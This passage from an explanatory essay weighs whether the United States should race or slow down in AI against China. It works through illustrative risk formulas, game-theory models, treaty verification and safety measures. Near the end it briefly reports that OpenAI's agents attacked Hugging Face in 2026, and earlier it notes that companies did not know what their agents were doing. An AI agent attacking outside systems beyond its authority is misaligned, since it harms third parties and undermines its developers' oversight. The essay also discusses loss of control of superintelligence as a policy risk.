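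Only parts of such a system exist. Nvidia has said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where their chips are, which would help count them. Export licences record some sales, but not smuggled chips. The two countries would also have to keep lowering a limit on computing as training methods improved.

The Biological Weapons Convention had no provision for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly expanded its germ weapons programme to tens of thousands of workers. American officials who worry that China would cheat on an AI agreement can point to this precedent. Chinese officials can cite the same case to ask why they should trust American companies that did not know what their own AI agents were doing.

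### Why negotiators doubt there will be a treaty

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who run the AI security company Gladstone AI, interviewed leading arms control negotiators about a treaty between the United States and China. They concluded that none was likely if present conditions continued. Jeremie Harris told the podcast host Liron Shapira that a treaty was a "non-starter" because it would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Chan also considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

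A president can make a less formal agreement without the Senate, as Barack Obama did with Iran in 2015, but the next president can abandon it, as Trump did in 2018. Harris expects Trump and Xi to negotiate directly after a disaster. In his example, 93 million people lose power for a month and two million die. He argues that the United States would then badly want China to stop, but would lack the technology to confirm that it had.

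That is a strong reason to develop verification now, because chips with new security features take years to design, manufacture and install, and two frightened governments would not have that long. Developing verification also does not commit anyone to a treaty. If talks never happen, a chip that can prove its location would still help the Commerce Department catch smugglers.

Some cooperation doesn't need verification. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told CBS News that a coordinated slowdown might be the wrong way to approach China. She suggested starting with shared cybersecurity practices and joint work against terrorists who misuse AI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has proposed "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks for its own security, whatever the other does. That approach would work for improving security and reporting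 incidents, but not for a long pause, because how much the United States would lose by pausing depends on whether China pauses too.

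## Whether racing or slowing lowers the total risk

Slowing down could make American AI safer but make a Chinese lead more likely, so it could lower or raise the total risk of catastrophe. To compare the two effects, let *q* be the chance that China takes the lead, *a* the chance of catastrophe if the United States leads, and *b* the chance of catastrophe if China leads. The total risk is (1 − *q*)*a* + *qb*.

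The numbers below are invented.

| Policy | *q* | *a* | *b* | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 10% | 10% | 15% | 10.5% |
| Slowing | 30% | 5% | 15% | 8% |

In this example, slowing triples the chance that the rival leads but halves the danger from American AI, so the total risk falls by 2.5 percentage points. If slowing raised *q* further, this advantage would shrink, and it would disappear when *q* reached 55%. The total risk from slowing would then be 10.5%, the same as from racing.

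Many officials would regret a Chinese lead even if no catastrophe followed, so the calculation also needs the harm of losing the lead, as a fraction of the harm of a catastrophe. Slowing cuts the risk of catastrophe by 2.5 points and raises the chance of losing the lead by 20 points. Racing is therefore better only if losing the lead is more than one-eighth as bad as a catastrophe. (This counts the lost lead as a harm even when a catastrophe follows it. Counting it only when the world survives raises the threshold from 12.5% to about 15%.)

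### Which numbers the two sides dispute

Changing one assumption at a time can reverse the answer.

| Change to the invented example | Racing | Slowing | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's lead is much more dangerous (*b* = 40%) | 13% | 15.5% | Racing |
| Slowing makes American AI only slightly safer (*a* = 9%) | 10.5% | 10.8% | Racing |
| Slowing usually loses the lead (*q* = 60%) | 10.5% | 11% | Racing |
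| Slowing costs none of the lead (*q* = 10%) | 10.5% | 6% | Slowing |
| The rival slows down too, which makes its AI safer (*b* = 5%) | 10.5% | 5% | Slowing |

When Speaker Mike Johnson warns that rushed rules would lose the race, he is claiming that *q* would rise steeply. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complains that Chinese models lack guardrails, he is claiming that *b* is high. Critics of racing mostly argue that extra time would greatly reduce *a*, or that China might slow down too, and few of them argue that a Chinese lead would be safe.

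President Trump could accept all of this and still favour racing, because he thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely. If every catastrophe risk in the original example were ten times smaller, the total risk would be 1.05% with racing and 0.8% with slowing, a difference of only a quarter of a percentage point. Racing would then be the better choice if losing the lead were more than one-eightieth as bad as a catastrophe, and most officials probably think it is.

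The formula treats *b* as fixed, although racing by the United States might push China to cut corners. It also counts only catastrophes caused by the leading country, but a developer in second place could lose control of its system too.

### How competition reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how teams racing to build the first powerful AI choose their level of safety. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

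A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between them. A rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1, and as good as the team's own success when *e* = 0. Enmity therefore works much like the harm of losing the lead in the calculation above.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities and the best team leads the second by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to cut its own safety to *s* − Δ, which would also be its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. The two options are equally good when *s* = Δ/*e*, so the leader can't be safer than that without tempting the second team to overtake it. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader's safety is 0.3, which means a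 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity raises its safety to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster to 40%.

This result supports both sides. A longer lead lets the leader be more careful, as Jay Clayton and Dario Amodei believe. But reducing hostility between the competitors has the same effect, and a country can try that without being ahead.

The race is also more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. With two teams, full enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if nobody knows how capable any team is, and about 67% if everyone knows. Teams take more risks when they can see that the race is close. Published estimates of the American lead could therefore do some harm, though Washington can't plan a slowdown without them.

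In the model, the leader uses its whole lead to improve safety, because a narrow win is worth as much as a large one. A government that wanted military superiority would try to keep some of its lead. The model also excludes enmity levels above 1, at which a competitor would prefer a disaster to its rival's success.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in a simplified race. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Nobody in the experiment could cause a real catastrophe, so it is weak evidence about governments. But if Chinese developers react the same way, a longer American lead could make American AI safer and Chinese AI more dangerous.

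### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

People who think an AI race is unavoidable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out this case for racing and reject it. They argue that supporters may overestimate the benefits of racing and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race.

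*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will race. The table uses the paper's illustrative payoffs, with the American payoff first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
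| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 10*p* from holding back and 1 + *p* from racing. Holding back is better if *p* is above one in nine. That threshold is low, but it depends on the payoffs. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, *p* would have to be above 50%. If winning alone were worth 12, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and racing would be better for the United States however likely China was to hold back.

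The dispute therefore depends on whether American leaders would still want to build superintelligence if they knew China would hold back. They might well want to if they expected to control it, but not if they saw a serious chance of losing control.

Katzke and Futerman try to rebut the usual argument for racing by starting from its own assumption, that superintelligence would overpower any military, including one with nuclear weapons. If so, they argue, losing control of it would be as dangerous as an enemy having it. They add that the small group controlling it could take over the United States, so winning the race might destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

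Katzke and Futerman's argument applies less well to officials who want American companies to sell the best AI and the military to use it. They accept that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. They also expect inspectors to distinguish easily between a superintelligence project and civilian AI, which is too optimistic while the same data centres are used for both.

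### When a pause would serve both countries

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates when two self-interested countries would pause. In its model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing country wins, and pausing carries none. The harm of losing control, *C*, is measured as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely. Unlike the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this one allows the harm of a catastrophe to exceed the harm of losing to a rival by any amount.

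Suppose the countries are level, the winner takes everything and the more capable country usually wins. The formulas in the paper's appendix then give these results:

- If *C* is below about 1.6, both countries race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to pause.
- Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

This changes when one country has a lead. Suppose one country would win 88% of the time if both followed the same policy, and *C* is 2. The leader then prefers to pause even if its rival races, although pausing alone cuts its chance of winning to 62%. The rival prefers to race, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion", and it is close to what American officials fear. The rival would pause too only if *C* were above about 3.6.

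Some of the model's assumptions favor a pause, including that pausing removes all the risk and that a country that pauses can still win. These assumptions fit a temporary halt for safety work better than a long ban. The 15% figure is the researchers' own interpretation of surveys whose answers vary widely. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer-reviewed. However, anyone can put other numbers into the formulas.

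*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, RAND, 2026) similarly found that adding existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. Both models depend on what leaders believe about the danger, so an American or Chinese president who thinks superintelligence is safe will race even if that belief is wrong.

### Prosperity as a reason to take the risk

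These race models do little to explain why people want AI. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when a society should continue rapid AI progress, given that it could bring both economic growth and extinction. In the simplest version of his model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction each year people use it.

Jones, an economist at Stanford, weighs the 10% that each additional year of AI adds to consumption against a 1% chance of losing everything. He concludes that people should stop AI when a year of life is worth ten times what they consume in a year, since 10% divided by 1% is ten. He starts from a value of about six, which rises as people get richer because they have more to lose.

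The result depends heavily on how much people gain from extra wealth. If every doubling of income improves life by the same amount, the best policy is to use AI for 40 years, which would make people about 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling improves life half as much as the one before, the best policy is to stop after four or five years, with an extinction risk of about 4%.

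Few politicians would openly accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, even for enormous wealth. But the model shows how two people who agree on the danger can disagree about slowing down if one expects much greater benefits from growth. The model includes no rival, so the case for speed doesn't depend only on China.

*'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, a forum post, adds temporary pauses to the model as an alternative to stopping permanently. In August 2025 its author reported an error in the code behind the results on pauses. In the corrected version, some pause was best in certain cases. Anyone who uses such a model to set policy should therefore check how much the answer depends on the assumptions and the code.

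### Racing now and spending the lead on safety later

Some supporters of racing want safety as much as the critics of racing do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead so that it could "cash in" part of it for safety work when AI began to improve itself. By then, he argued, researchers would be studying the dangerous systems themselves rather than weaker versions.

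In the invented example, suppose the United States races until its models become dangerous and then slows down. Then *a* might be the safer 5%, and *q* might rise only to 20%. The total risk would be 7%, compared with 8% for slowing from the start. But if the government and companies never slow down, the risk stays at 10.5%. Racing first is therefore less risky than slowing now only if the chance that they later slow down as promised is above about 71%.

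Companies have occasionally slowed down for safety. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. OpenAI spent about seven months testing and adjusting GPT-4 after finishing its training in August 2022. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 went further because they stopped some training as well as delaying releases.

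These examples show that companies can delay a product by months or a training run by weeks, but none shows that a company would give up most of its lead. OpenAI's 2026 pauses came after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's delay in 2022 also shows that waiting can help a competitor, since OpenAI became the best-known AI company while Claude was still unreleased.

No government has publicly given up a national AI lead for the sake of safety. The closest historical case is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. In 1946 the United States tried to use that lead to get a safety agreement. It proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority and offered to give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, the United States refused, and the talks failed. The United States kept building bombs, and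 the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that Aschenbrenner's plan would go better. The United States would first have to reach superintelligence without provoking a war with China, and then pressure Beijing into accepting its rules. It would also have to want a safety agreement at that point, but Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

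Officials could more easily use a lead in AI to slow down if they decided in advance how many months of delay would follow once a company crossed a threshold like those IFP proposes. No federal plan does this yet, so a promise to slow down later depends on future leaders giving up an advantage just as it becomes most valuable.

### Whether a large lead would invite an attack

If Chinese leaders believed that an American company was about to build an AI that could defeat their military, they might try to stop the company first. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Meta's Alexandr Wang made this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect rival powers to sabotage any attempt at AI dominance, first with spying and cyberattacks and, if those fail, with physical attacks on data centres. They call the resulting standoff "mutual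 assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the leading country faces a problem whether or not rivals can spy on its project. If they can, they can steal the research and keep up, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack. A rival might hope that a limited cyber or conventional strike would not lead to nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which trailing countries regularly ended up fighting the leader.

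Rendall and colleagues give several good reasons to doubt that China would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. Cyberattacks might not stop a project, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres would be extraordinarily dangerous. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countries could protect their nuclear weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. But Rendall and colleagues also point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that tension over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, already gives the two countries a reason to fight.

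In the case where slowing usually loses the lead, racing had the lower risk by half a percentage point. A 1% chance that racing leads to nuclear war would reverse that result if officials consider such a war as bad as an AI catastrophe. However, slowing could also lead to war, since American leaders might attack China if it were about to take a decisive lead.

If sabotage works, it also weakens the main argument for racing. The United States could slow down and still disrupt a Chinese project before it gave China a decisive advantage, so losing the lead would be less dangerous. If sabotage doesn't work, China has less reason to try it, and a large American lead is safer. Officials can't consistently claim both that the United States could protect its own project from sabotage and that it could easily disrupt China's.

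*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes opposing views on whether moving quickly could make war less likely. Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could improve stability, while Miles Brundage warns that unrestrained competition risks disaster. Speed could shorten the period in which neither government knows who is ahead or what AI can do. But the experiment on race behaviour suggests that a country that learned it was behind might take more risks.

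### When a mistake cannot be undone

Calculating average harm can seem the wrong way to think about extinction. The physicist Arthur Compton thought no benefit could justify risking it. When he considered whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run "the chance of drawing the final curtain on mankind".

His rule doesn't always favour slowing down. Someone who cares only about avoiding catastrophe should choose the policy with the lower total risk. In the invented example that is slowing, unless a rival's AI is dangerous enough to make racing the safer choice. In Katzke and Futerman's example, building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control, while holding back carries a 20% chance that China builds it first. If American leaders consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. Compton's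 rule only helps if there is an option with almost no risk, such as an agreement that both countries keep.

Irreversibility is a stronger argument for waiting when officials expect to learn something in the meantime. Suppose they think the danger of racing is either 2% or 18%, with equal probability, and a year of research would tell them which. Racing immediately would carry an average risk of 10%. If they waited, they could race in the 2% case and take precautions in the 18% case. If those precautions reduced the danger to 5%, the average risk would be 3.5%. Waiting would therefore lower the total risk if it added less than 6.5 percentage points of other risk, such as the risk from letting a more careless rival take the lead.

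That argument is weaker if the year would teach researchers little, as it might if the dangerous behaviour appeared only in more powerful models. A Chinese lead might also be permanent. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could let a dictatorship rule indefinitely, in which case a slowdown could also be a mistake nobody could correct. The same could happen with an American superintelligence.

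A single calculation also leaves out the risk that accumulates when a country repeats the same gamble. If a government accepts a 10% risk with each of five generations of AI, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 41%. Officials may find each decision reasonable, especially if the previous generation caused no disaster. They should consider the total risk over the whole race before they approve the next model.

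### Safety measures that cost little of the lead

The United States could also reduce the danger of its own AI without slowing down. In the original example, if better safeguards cut *a* from 10% to about 7.2% while *q* stayed at 10%, racing would carry the same 8% risk as slowing. Better security for model weights could reduce *q* as well, because China would have fewer chances to steal an American model.

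Fist and colleagues looked for policies that would be worth having even if automated AI research turns out to be harmless, and that would neither put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage nor slow the spread of existing AI. Their 23 recommendations include ways to check compliance with international agreements and technology to help society recover from AI-driven disruptions. For example, a power grid that can restart quickly after an attack would reduce the harm from any country's AI.

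A second RAND study, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), recommends preparing for advanced AI without trying either to win the race or to restrict its pace. It proposes making the AI industry more resilient and developing defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The practical advantage is that officials can start without first agreeing on *q*, *a* or *b*.

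The United States could also make Chinese AI safer. Rendall and colleagues argue that no country benefits if a rival loses control of superintelligence, so a government that finds a better way to control AI should share it. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing an AI safety method would reduce *b*, which an American slowdown might not do.

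Officials have reason to object to sharing some of this work with China, because a method for making AI follow instructions also makes it more useful. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, partly to make AI safer, and it later helped turn language models into commercial products such as ChatGPT. Officials would have to limit sharing to methods that help developers control a model but do little to make it more capable, and experts may not agree on which methods those are.

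They also disagree about which measures involve no trade-off. A company that has to report every incident may only need to hire a few more lawyers, or it may delay a release for weeks while it decides what counts as an incident. Officials who distrust regulation expect small duties to grow, while critics of the companies expect them to drop voluntary measures that become expensive. Even on the list by Fist and colleagues, one item is disputed, which is extending the American lead over China to buy time. Tighter chip controls might extend that lead, but they could also increase hostility between the two countries, which makes a race more dangerous in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

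Better safeguards could widen the disagreement about slowing down. Suppose they cut *a* from 10% to 7%, and slowing would still halve it. The risk would then be 7.8% with racing and just under 7% with slowing. Slowing would still be safer, but racing would be the better choice if losing the lead were more than about 4% as bad as a catastrophe, down from 12.5% without the new safeguards. Officials who want to race therefore have their own reason to fund better safeguards, while critics may worry that these will make a slowdown harder to justify.
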